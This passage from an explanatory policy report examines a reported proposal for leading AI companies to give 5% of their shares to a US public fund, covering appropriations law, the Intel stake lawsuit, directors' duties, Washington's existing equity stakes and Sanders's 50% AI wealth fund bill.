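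### Paying the proceeds to Americans

Congress's control is strongest once the shares produce money. A law dating from 1849 requires an official who receives money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury. The Constitution then requires an appropriation, a law that permits spending, before anyone can withdraw the money.

A department with permission to hold shares could keep them because they are not money, but any dividends or proceeds from selling them would go into the Treasury. If Alphabet gave the government shares that paid $900 million in dividends in a year, the president could not divide that money among Americans without an appropriation from Congress. A fund created without Congress might therefore grow for decades without being able to pay anyone.

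The general gift laws for Treasury and Commerce are a partial exception. They let each secretary keep donated money and the proceeds from selling donated property in a separate account and spend them on the department's work. Officials would have to argue that a national dividend counts as such work, which would be hard to defend.

Congress could solve the problem with a permanent appropriation, which would allow payments every year without a new vote. Social Security pensions work this way. But a later Congress could repeal the appropriation. A private trust could pay people directly because its money would never belong to the government.

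### Can Trump Accounts hold OpenAI shares?

Children could not hold OpenAI shares in Trump Accounts under the current law. Congress created the accounts in July 2025, and they opened for contributions on 4 July 2026, two days after the Financial Times reported the 5% proposal. Section 530A of the tax code restricts what the accounts can hold until the start of the year in which the child turns 18. Every investment must be a mutual fund or exchange-traded fund that:

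- tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or another index made up mainly of American shares on which futures contracts trade
- charges no more than 0.1% a year in fees
- does not borrow to increase its returns.

Shares in a single company fail this test, whether or not the company has gone public. A fund that held shares in every leading AI company would also fail, because the law excludes indexes that cover one industry. The Treasury secretary can add conditions but cannot remove these, so using Trump Accounts, as Bessent reportedly prefers, would require a change in the law.

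The rules on contributions are more flexible:

| Who contributes | Limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Parents, relatives and others | $5,000 per child each year in total | The child must be under 18 |
| Employers | $2,500 per employee each year | Counts towards the child's $5,000 |
| Federal government, under a pilot programme | $1,000, once | The child must be a US citizen born from 2025 to 2028 |
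| Governments and charities | No limit | Every child in a broad group must get the same amount |

The option in the last row needs no new law. The OpenAI Foundation could sell shares and split the cash among all children with accounts. At the March valuation, selling 5% of OpenAI would again provide about $580 per child. In December 2025, the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife Susan made a similar charitable pledge of $6.25 billion for the accounts of 25 million children.

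This would be a gift of money, however, rather than a lasting share in AI. The cash would go into index funds, which would hold OpenAI shares only after the company had gone public and joined the index. The foundation would also find it hard to sell so many shares before then.

The federal government could make the same kind of contribution, but it would need an appropriation first.

### The lawsuit over the government's Intel stake

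A court may soon consider whether the government can take shares in a company without specific permission from Congress. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the chipmaker's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department on 5 March 2026. He is challenging the August 2025 deal in which the government took about 10% of Intel and released $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded the company.

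*Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) argues that no law allowed the government to acquire the shares. The CHIPS Act, which funded most of the grants, provides for grants and loan guarantees but does not mention taking equity in return. Paisner therefore wants the court to declare the contract void and cancel the shares.

Paisner also accuses Intel's directors of breaching their duties to the company by giving away its stock for "no meaningful consideration", meaning nothing of real value. His complaint cites Trump's boast that he had paid "zero" for Intel. The case is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf because its directors are unlikely to sue themselves.

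According to *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026), the evidence includes Intel's notes of a call in which David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

Paisner filed the suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. The Commerce Department moved it to federal court on 10 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). On 21 May, Intel and the government both asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss the case, according to the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). In early December he had not yet ruled, and a hearing was due on 10 December.

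A ruling for Paisner would make it much riskier for the government to accept OpenAI's shares without a new law. Because OpenAI volunteered, its shareholders would find it harder to claim that the government coerced the directors. But they could make a stronger case that the company got nothing in return, since Intel received its grants early. A rival that joined the 5% proposal under pressure might face both complaints.

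An earlier case shows that shareholders can win the legal argument and still get nothing. In 2015, a judge found that the Federal Reserve had lacked the power to demand shares in AIG in return for its 2008 rescue loan. He awarded no damages because the shareholders would probably have lost everything without the loan. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that the claims belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, and threw them out. Paisner is trying to bring the company's own claim through a derivative suit, but Judge Andrews could still dismiss it without deciding whether the stake is legal.

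Without shareholders to sue, there might be nobody to challenge a donation. Press points out that companies which benefit from a government stake have little reason to sue, and that other people usually can't show the direct harm a court requires. He thinks a competitor might be able to challenge a federal contract by arguing that the government had a financial interest in the winner. Anthropic or Google could try this if OpenAI gave shares and they did not.

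Even if nobody sued at first, the fund's ownership of its shares would remain uncertain. Intel warned its investors that a court or another branch of government could later find its deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

### Bills that would regulate government stakes

Congress was already considering rules for government stakes in companies before the July story, but none of the main proposals would authorise the AI fund. The most relevant is a House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president support industries needed for national defence. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

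If the government bought shares with Defense Production Act money, the bill would require it to keep its stake in a company below 15% and sell it as soon as commercially feasible, according to the legislative news site Legis1. Officials would also have to certify that the company could not raise more equity from private investors "on commercially reasonable terms", as *DPA Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments* (2026) explains.

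A 5% stake in OpenAI would be below the 15% limit, but OpenAI could hardly meet the requirement that it be unable to raise private money after announcing $122 billion of it in March. The duty to sell would also conflict with a fund meant to make Americans long-term owners. The bill covers investments the government pays for and doesn't mention a general dividend. Patterson more accurately described it as a "legal container" for the stakes the government already holds.

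Other proposals were narrower still. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have banned using Defense Production Act funds to buy any equity. Senators proposed a $250 million Pentagon account for equity investments, limited to critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026).

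The full House had not taken up the Defense Production Act bill by June. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and the Democrats, who won control of both houses in November, will have to decide whether to reintroduce it.

### What OpenAI's directors may give away

Delaware law, which governs OpenAI Group, lets companies make donations for the public welfare, but directors must still act loyally and carefully. Courts usually defer to directors' business decisions unless the directors had a conflict of interest, failed to inform themselves or wasted the company's assets.

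The size of the gift would be the main difficulty. In 1969, a Delaware court upheld a company's gift of $528,000 to a charitable foundation because the amount was reasonable. As a guide, the judge used the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which was then 5% of a company's yearly taxable income. OpenAI would give away 5% of the entire company while making heavy losses.

If OpenAI issued new shares for the fund, Delaware law would also require the company to receive something in return, though "any benefit to the corporation" would be enough. The directors might point to public goodwill or a better relationship with the government. That would help them answer a shareholder who accused them of waste, but it would strengthen the suspicion that OpenAI was buying favour from officials who regulate it.

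OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have more discretion than most directors. They must weigh its public purpose and the interests of other people it affects, as well as shareholders' financial interests. While OpenAI remains private, only shareholders who together own at least 2% can sue over how the directors balance these interests. At the March valuation, 2% was worth about $17 billion, so very few investors could bring such a case alone. Smaller shareholders could still sue over a conflict of interest or waste.

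The board could reduce the risk by asking shareholders to approve the gift after telling them about its costs and the directors' own interests.

### The OpenAI Foundation's charitable duties

The foundation could avoid these problems by giving shares it already owns, but its directors must use its assets for its charitable purpose. That purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. A fund for Americans would help about 4% of the world's population. Charities often concentrate on one country, so this alone wouldn't make the gift improper, but the directors would have to explain why it was a good use of almost a fifth of the foundation's shares.

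They would also have to show that the gift was not mainly for the company's benefit. This would be difficult because Microsoft and the other investors would profit from any goodwill from the gift, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

The foundation is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorney general of either state can go to court if a charity misuses its assets. Both attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring before it went ahead. An act of Congress creating the fund would not by itself remove their power to question the foundation's gift.

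### The harder case of Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet and Meta have no special public purpose to weigh against their shareholders' interests. Their directors can support charities, but they normally have to justify this as good for the company in the long run. At the November values, a 5% gift from either company would exceed its 2024 profit, which was about $100 billion for Alphabet and $62 billion for Meta.

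Stock exchange rules might not require a shareholder vote, since the main rule on issuing shares below market price applies to issues of 20% or more. If the boards held a vote anyway, Mark Zuckerberg could decide it at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin could together decide it at Alphabet, because they hold a majority of the votes. But a vote that the founders controlled would give the directors little protection if other shareholders sued.

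Those other shareholders include pension funds and millions of Americans with retirement savings in index funds. They would pay for part of the gift through their existing shares and get some of it back through the public fund. Someone with large savings could lose more than they gained.

The founders are free to donate their own shares, which would avoid most of these objections. Congress could also require the companies to contribute. That would largely protect directors from claims that they had given away shareholders' property, but the companies could then challenge the law as unconstitutional.

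## How does the offer compare with the stakes Washington already holds?

The Trump administration has announced stakes in about 40 companies since January 2025, but OpenAI's terms were unusual. Other companies got money, loans or government approvals in return for their shares, whereas OpenAI reportedly asked for nothing and wanted the returns to go to citizens. Its gift alone, at $42.6 billion, would also have been worth more than the government has committed to all its other stakes together.

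### The portfolio since 2025

In July 2026, when the 5% proposal became public, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* listed 30 announced deals worth $26.7 billion. The Commerce Department took part in 17, the Defense Department in seven, the Development Finance Corporation (a federal bank that mainly supports projects abroad) in six and the Energy Department in two. The agency figures total 32, probably because some deals involved two agencies. A later edition, Hillman (2026), counted 37 deals worth $27.6 billion on 30 July. By late October the count had reached 43 deals worth about $30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026).

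The newer deals are much smaller. The first 30 averaged about $890 million, with Intel accounting for a third of that money, while the next 13 averaged roughly $250 million.

No federal agency publishes a full list of the government's stakes, so totals vary by source. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the total at 40 in October, according to *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026). The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* leaves out the Development Finance Corporation's ordinary investments because Congress expressly authorized that agency in 2018 to buy shares. The corporation is the only one of the four agencies with clear legal authority to own equity, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026).

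Both counts include shares the government doesn't own yet. On 22 October, for example, Commerce signed letters of intent to give four companies $389 million for research in exchange for non-voting shares. Either side may still withdraw before signing a final contract. Some other entries are warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price.

Nine of Washington's first 16 deals were in critical minerals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* describes the deals' general aims as protecting supply chains and strengthening American technology. Later deals have been in quantum computing and nuclear fusion, and one was for a 35% stake in a company competing for Venezuelan oil business.

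Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said after the Intel deal that the stakes were "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". But the administration has not put them into a fund, and no single agency manages all of them.

### How the government got almost 10% of Intel

Intel is the largest holding and the best documented. In August 2025 Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met him in the Oval Office on 11 August, and Intel signed the deal on 22 August. Intel's board minutes, made public through the shareholder lawsuit over the stake, describe the government's proposed terms as "not, in their current form, attractive to the company" (Stan). Two days later the directors approved a deal. OpenAI, by contrast, was itself the one to raise the idea of a stake.

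Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August sets out the price. The government agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion, all of it from support programmes in which Intel already had a place:

| Source of the money | Amount | Shares in return | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants for factories | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave, a CHIPS Act programme for military chips | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 |
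| Total | $8.87 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

The total came to about 9.9% of the company. Intel issued the first batch of shares on 27 August, when it received the $5.695 billion. It put the second batch in escrow with a third party, which releases the shares as the government makes the Secure Enclave payments. If Intel never receives some of that money, the government still gets half of the corresponding shares for nothing, and the other half are cancelled.

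Commerce also dropped several conditions of Intel's original grant agreement, as Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August shows. The agreement had required Intel to reach construction milestones, follow workforce rules and share some of its cash flow with the government if its factories did very well. The shares therefore weren't quite free for taxpayers, since the government gave up one claim on Intel's future success in exchange for another.

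The government received five-year warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but it can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips, falls below 51%. The warrants mainly make selling the factories expensive. At a share price of $63, the government could buy the shares for about $10 billion less than they were worth, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

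The government's stake in Intel is passive, with no board seat and no special right to information. The government must vote for the directors Intel's board nominates and follow the board's recommendations on other proposals, but it can vote freely on anything that would break the deal or seriously damage its relationship with Intel.

Passive votes still make it harder for other shareholders to oppose the board. If every shareholder votes, opponents normally need just over half the votes. With 10% committed to the board, they need about 56% of the remaining votes. With a 5% stake in OpenAI on the same terms, they would need about 53%, though this would not apply to choosing directors, whom the OpenAI Foundation appoints.

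Intel also warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws. It earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States. OpenAI sells worldwide too, but it would have a better defence than Intel because the government would not have paid for its shares.

### What Intel's share price can and cannot show

The Intel stake shows a large paper profit, but its value has changed greatly within a few months. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, compared the June peak with the price in early November. The December price comes from *Intel Aktie* (2026), a German market report. All the values include the shares in escrow.

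| Date | Intel share price | Value of 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, deal price | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| 22 June 2026, record close | $140.94 | $61.1 billion |
| 27 October 2026 | $93.74 | $40.6 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion |
| 3 December 2026 | $63.06 | $27.3 billion |

On 2 July, the day the Financial Times reported the 5% proposal, Trump told CNBC, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months". Even at the record close ten days earlier, the gain was about $52 billion. By early December it was about $18 billion, still a very good return on an $8.9 billion investment.

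The government could not have sold at the June price because its contract barred it from selling any shares until 27 August 2026, a year after the deal closed. Since then it has been able to sell only through large offerings that banks spread among many investors, and it cannot sell the shares in escrow until Intel receives the matching payments. The public has not received any of the gain. Federal budget rules treat buying shares as spending and provide little way to record a later rise in their value, according to research that Roytburg cites.

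It is also hard to tell how much of the rise in Intel's share price came from the government's involvement. In July, Mallaby said that the shares had gained almost 400% since the deal, far more than an index of American-listed chip companies. This could reflect confidence in the government's support, including officials' efforts to find Intel customers. But investors were enthusiastic about AI chips generally, and Intel's own business was improving, with data centre revenue up 78% in the quarter it reported in October.

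Intel's fall looks more like the rest of the industry's. From their record highs in June to early November, shares in Intel and the chip designer Arm both fell 60%, and shares in Marvell, another chip designer, fell 55%. Government ownership didn't protect Intel's shareholders from a general fall in chip stocks. Intel also had its own problems, and its shares dropped 29% the day after it published a disappointing forecast.

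Nvidia's investment in Intel offers a rough comparison. Nvidia bought $5 billion of Intel shares at $23.28 each, in a deal that closed in December 2025. By 6 November 2026, its stake was worth 2.4 times what it had paid, compared with 2.75 times for the government's. So a private company without any power over Intel did almost as well. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of government support, because anything officials did to help Intel would also have raised the value of Nvidia's stake.

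A higher share price can't show that buying the Intel stake was good policy. Mallaby pointed out that that judgment depends on the goal. Intel had cut about 15% of its workforce since the deal, which is a poor result if the goal was jobs, but a stronger Intel would help if the goal was to depend less on Taiwanese factories. He added that the government could have helped Intel without owning any of it.

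Intel's gains are an even weaker guide to OpenAI. The government bought its Intel stake below the market price, at a time when investors expected little of the company. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation already assumed that it would do extremely well, which left less room to exceed expectations. A fund that paid nothing for its shares could not lose money on them, but a fall like Intel's would cut a $42.6 billion stake to about $17 billion, which could disappoint people who were counting on a dividend.

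### Minerals, steel, quantum computers and chip exports

The Pentagon's July 2025 deal with MP Materials responds to a clearer shortage. The company runs the only working rare-earth mine in the United States. Rare earths go into the powerful magnets used in missiles, cars and robots, and China controls most of the steps between the mine and the magnet. In *The Shareholder State*, Crebo-Rediker (2026) argues that China's willingness to cut off exports has forced the United States to stop relying on markets alone for these supplies.

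The Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred stock, which usually gets dividends before ordinary shares do. It can convert the stock into ordinary shares at $30.03 each and has a warrant to buy 11.2 million more at the same price. Doing both would give it about 24.5 million shares, or roughly 15% of the company.

Besides taking equity, the Pentagon promised MP Materials a $150 million loan and guaranteed a minimum price for the company's main rare-earth product for ten years, according to Mason, Sainz and colleagues. If the market price falls below that minimum, for example because Chinese producers flood the market, the Pentagon pays the difference. Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025), in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, add that the deal included profit sharing and a commitment to buy the company's products.

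In June 2025 the government allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel on condition that Washington received a "golden share". This share lets the government veto certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters abroad, but gives it no ordinary claim on dividends or on the company's value. A passive stake in OpenAI would do almost the opposite, giving the public money but very little control.

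The Commerce Department announced stakes in nine quantum computing companies in May 2026. Enki AI's *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes* puts the planned funding at $2 billion. In July, Roytburg said these deals were closer to outlines of terms than to signed contracts. The deals show that the government is willing to back several competitors at once, as it would under the 5% proposal.

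Some payments to the government involve no ownership. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Nvidia's rate was 25% by January 2026, according to a Foreign Policy article cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The State as Shareholder* (2026). On $1 billion of sales, a 15% share brings the government $150 million even if the company makes no profit. The government gets nothing if those sales stop, and it doesn't benefit when the rest of the company grows. Nvidia and AMD also openly agreed to pay for permission to sell a product, and nobody has reported such an exchange in OpenAI's case.

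The table compares these arrangements with the 5% proposal.

| Deal | What the government gave | What it received | Legal authority | Voting rights | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.9 billion from CHIPS Act programmes, partly still to be paid | About 9.9% of the shares, plus warrants | CHIPS Act, under challenge in court | Votes with the board on most matters | National security and American chipmaking |
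| MP Materials | $400 million, a loan and a price guarantee | Rights to about 15% of the shares | Defense Production Act, though lawyers disagree | Preferred stock usually has few votes before conversion | A rare-earth supply outside China |
| US Steel | Approval of the sale to Nippon Steel | Golden share with no ordinary financial claim | National security review of foreign takeovers | Veto over certain decisions | Protecting American steelmaking |
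| Nine quantum companies | About $2 billion, planned | Minority stakes | CHIPS Act, with the same doubts as Intel | Depend on the final contracts | Technological leadership |
| Nvidia and AMD | Licences to sell certain chips in China | 15% of the revenue, no shares | Unclear | None | Revenue for the government |
| 5% proposal | Nothing, as reported | Up to 5% of each leading AI company | Probably needs a new law | Not reported | Returns for citizens |

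### How the 5% proposal differs

OpenAI's proposed stake would not be the first to cost American taxpayers nothing. The government paid nothing for its golden share in US Steel, and in October 2026 it agreed to take about 4% of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries under a plan in which Japan, rather than the United States, would finance two new factories. But US Steel's owners were able to sell the company and GlobalFoundries would get its factories, whereas the reported terms gave OpenAI nothing in return except any goodwill the gift earned.

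The usual reasons for government investment also fit OpenAI poorly. Intel was struggling when the government invested, and MP Materials could not easily compete with subsidised Chinese producers. OpenAI was losing money heavily in July, but private investors had just promised it $122 billion. Mallaby noted that several leading AI developers are American and thought the country would probably manage well enough if OpenAI disappeared.

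The clearest difference is how the returns would be used. The Alaska model would pay people directly, while any dividends or sale proceeds from Washington's existing stakes go to the government. Officials have said that those stakes should benefit the public too. When Commerce announced seven deals in July, for instance, it said the shares would "enhance the return for the U.S. taxpayer" (Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*).

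Trump could propose the same for the shares Washington already holds. If the government had sold its whole Intel stake at the early December price and divided the money among everyone in the country, each person would have received about $80, less than the $125 from OpenAI's offer at the March valuation. The government would also have to wait for the escrow shares before it could pay the full $80.

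The proposal would also make the government's holdings much larger. In November, 5% stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta would have been worth about $405 billion, more than 13 times the sum committed to all 43 deals on the Council on Foreign Relations' list.

### The stakes of 2008 and 2009

Governments used to buy into companies mainly during emergencies. *Equity Stakes* (Sancho, 2026) found that such purchases jumped in 2009, when European countries rescued their banks, and again in 2020 during the pandemic. The US government bought its 2025 stakes without a comparable crisis.

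In October 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, a $700 billion rescue fund that the Treasury used to take stakes in large banks and General Motors. AIG's rescue had begun a few weeks earlier with a loan from the Federal Reserve, and the Treasury later added money from the fund.

The government wanted to stabilise AIG and General Motors and then sell its shares. It sold its last AIG shares in 2012, making about $23 billion on the rescue, and its last General Motors shares in 2013, losing more than $10 billion. Officials could defend the loss because they had invested to prevent a collapse. A public wealth fund couldn't defend losses on its AI shares that way, because its whole purpose would be to earn a return for citizens.

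The fund would have no natural moment to sell its shares. The government did not exit all of its 2008 rescues quickly. It still controlled the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac more than 15 years after taking them over. The 5% proposal would aim for lasting ownership from the start, so the fund would need rules that could last through several presidencies.

Congress also set up much closer supervision of the 2008 rescue fund than today's stakes receive. A special inspector general reported to Congress every quarter, a separate panel reviewed the Treasury's decisions, and Congress's audit office checked the spending. Even so, the inspector general told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers were not finding out what companies did with the money.

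The current portfolio has no equivalent system, and private companies often have no public financial filings to check. A fund that held OpenAI shares before the company's IPO would have had the same problem. The 2008 rules were also not designed for a president whose accounts buy shares in a company the government partly owns. Ethics filings show that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, seven months after his administration took its stake. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets.

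## How does it differ from Sanders's 50% plan and from taxing AI companies?

Sanders's bill would take 50% of each company instead of 5%, by law instead of by agreement, and would give a public commission the shares' voting rights. Taxes on AI sales or profits would raise money without making the government an owner. For a profitable company, a 5% stake would bring the public about as much as raising the tax rate on its profits by four percentage points. The stake and the tax increase would differ mainly in when the money arrived and how easily someone could stop it.

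### A stock tax that repeats

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would require every company it covered to issue new shares to a fund in the Treasury until the fund owned half of the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 rather than hand over 50 existing ones. This would halve every existing owner's percentage stake.

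Sanders calls his 50% plan a one-time tax, but it would also apply whenever a company issued new shares. If the company sold new shares to investors or paid its staff in them, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free.

Suppose a company is worth $1,000 billion and the fund owns half of it. The company then raises $100 billion from new investors, who pay a fair price. It is now worth $1,100 billion. The fund still owns half, or $550 billion, and the new investors own $100 billion. That leaves $450 billion for the earlier private owners, who had $500 billion before. In effect, $50 billion, half the amount raised, has moved from them to the fund. For the $122 billion that OpenAI announced in March, the transfer would have been $61 billion. Under the 5% proposal, as reported, companies would have given shares to the fund only once.

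A company that underpaid would owe 60% of its shares instead of 50%. A company generally could not avoid the requirement by moving its legal home abroad if it kept the same owners or still ran its business from the United States.

### Which companies would owe the tax

Sanders describes his target as the biggest AI companies, but the threshold is much lower than that suggests. A company would owe the tax if it took in more than $200 million a year from AI, which OpenAI does about every two days. The bill calls such companies "systemically important" without any test of whether their failure would hurt the wider economy. It covers four kinds of business:

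- developing, distributing or selling AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a level the leading developers had reached by 2023
- AI data centres
- chips, computers and networking equipment for AI
- advanced robots.

Nvidia would therefore owe half its AI business, as would many companies that have never trained a large model.

Companies would have to separate their AI work from any other businesses within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Alphabet would have to split Google's AI from its search engine and advertising, and the tax would apply only to the AI part. The separation would settle what the public's stake covered, which the 5% proposal left unclear, but 90 days is very little time. The telephone company AT&T took about two years to break itself up after agreeing to in 1982.

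The bill would also stop a company with other businesses from holding an AI company. Read literally, that rule would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI.

### Votes and board seats

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the commissioners from congressional leaders' lists, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would put as many representatives on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. They could do so at shareholders' expense, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

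With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass anything. It would usually win, because many small shareholders never vote. Founders could not rely on shares with extra votes to keep control, since the fund would receive half of every class. If Meta's AI business kept Meta's share structure, Zuckerberg could no longer outvote all the other shareholders combined.

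Sanders took the idea of a stock tax, but not the 50% rate, from law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. Bearer-Friend said on Stanford Law School's podcast *The Case for a Public Share in AI* (2026) that their article had proposed a "non-controlling interest" and that a stake as large as 50% made the fund's governance matter more. Polcz helped draft the bill, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill Based on Professor Polcz's Research*, so the two are not neutral judges of it.

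A 5% stake would also be non-controlling, but professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz oppose a voluntary version. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they predict that private deals would give the public non-voting shares or a contractual claim on revenue, either of which this administration or the next could cancel without anyone else's approval. An act of Congress creating the fund would reduce that risk even if the companies gave their shares voluntarily.

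### Does the $1,000 payment add up?

The fund would be worth $7 trillion, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The multiplication is right:

| | Sanders's 50% | A 5% stake in the same companies |
|---|---|---|
| Combined value of the companies | $14 trillion | $14 trillion |
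| Size of the fund | $7 trillion | $700 billion |
| Yearly payout at 5% | $350 billion | $35 billion |
| Per person, for 340 million people | $1,029 | $103 |

The $103 estimate is about twice the $48 a year that a 5% stake in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta could pay, because it covers more companies and uses a slightly higher payout rate.

The $14 trillion is harder to check because Sanders's office did not list the companies behind it. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. Anthropic announced a valuation of $965 billion in May, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms*. A half stake in both companies would pay each American only about $134 a year. Most of the $1,000 would have to come from chipmakers, cloud computing companies and other large businesses, and the bill would exclude any part of their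 value unrelated to AI.

The payment is also less certain than Sanders's announcement implies. The bill would authorise Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, but Congress would still have to vote for the money and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of payments. The fund would not have to sell shares to cover a payout, and if the commission kept them all, it could pass on only the companies' dividends. At 0.5% of the companies' value, these would come to about $100 per person.

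Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the fund to sell shares regularly and think it could do so without losing influence. That seems optimistic. To raise $350 billion each year, the fund would have to make more than four share sales the size of Anthropic's IPO. If it sold 5% of its shares annually, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years.

Sanders's office also claimed that if the companies lost value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would own half of each company and so would bear half of any fall in its value. If share prices halved, the yearly payment would drop to about $515.

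### Objections to the bill

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, attacked Sanders's plan on X on 5 June. He blamed Altman and Amodei for frightening the public with predictions of mass job losses and wrote that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He objected more seriously to government control, because he feared that officials who owned AI companies could use their models to watch Americans, rewrite history and enforce political conformity.

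This objection applies much more strongly to Sanders's bill than to a passive 5% stake. Directors who hold half the seats on a board could press a company to change what its chatbot tells people, while a passive shareholder has no such power. But a government can put pressure on an AI company without owning shares, as the export controls on Anthropic showed a week after Sacks wrote. On the Stanford podcast, Polcz answered similar worries by repeating Sanders's point that the alternative is to leave these decisions to a few executives.

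Opponents also expect the courts to strike the tax down. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without "just compensation". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that seizing half a company's stock is a taking even if Congress calls it a tax, because otherwise the government could seize a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land.

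Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case shows that a tax need not be in cash, but Maryland took only a tenth of the oyster packers' empty shells. Sanders's plan would take half of each company, along with voting power over how it is run.

The other constitutional problem is that Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Glogower (2024), in *Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power*, writes that the modern Supreme Court has made this rule the most important limit on federal taxation. If judges ruled the stock tax direct, Wyoming, which has about 0.17% of the population and no leading AI developer, would have to supply about $12 billion of the $7 trillion in shares. Sanders's bill labels the tax an excise, a tax on an activity, to avoid this rule. In their original article, *Sharing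 the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz expected lawsuits on both grounds and called the reach of the direct-tax rule "far from certain". A company that truly volunteered its shares would raise neither problem.

The legal argument reflects a disagreement about whether the public already owns part of AI. Sanders's bill calls AI a "public resource" because developers trained their models on people's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without asking. According to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The Volokh Conspiracy adds that almost every product draws on earlier knowledge, and that creators whose work a company used illegally can sue. Polcz answers that a language model is made of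 people's actual words, unlike an aircraft, which is made of metal and bolts.

Polcz has identified a real difference, which is a reasonable argument for some kind of compensation. But it doesn't justify setting the rate at 50%, and it hardly explains why a company that makes robots or network switches should owe the same as one that trained on millions of books.

The most practical objection concerns investment. American Action Forum argues that politically directed boards would slow innovation, and analysts told The Center Square, a news service, that AI companies would move abroad. Professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider any forecast speculative and think AI is lucrative enough to withstand the tax. They were defending a non-controlling stake, however, which would deter fewer investors than a 50% stake. Neither side estimates the effect on investment.

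The design of Sanders's tax makes the problem worse. A start-up with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but at $201 million it would owe half its shares, so potential investors would have to plan for that loss. The matching rule would make each later funding round more expensive for the owners. OpenAI, which relies on new investment to cover its losses, would suffer more than Alphabet, which can pay for data centres out of its profits.

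Sanders told NPR that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the plan (*Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*). The bill had little chance of passing while Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

### Anthropic's capital accounts

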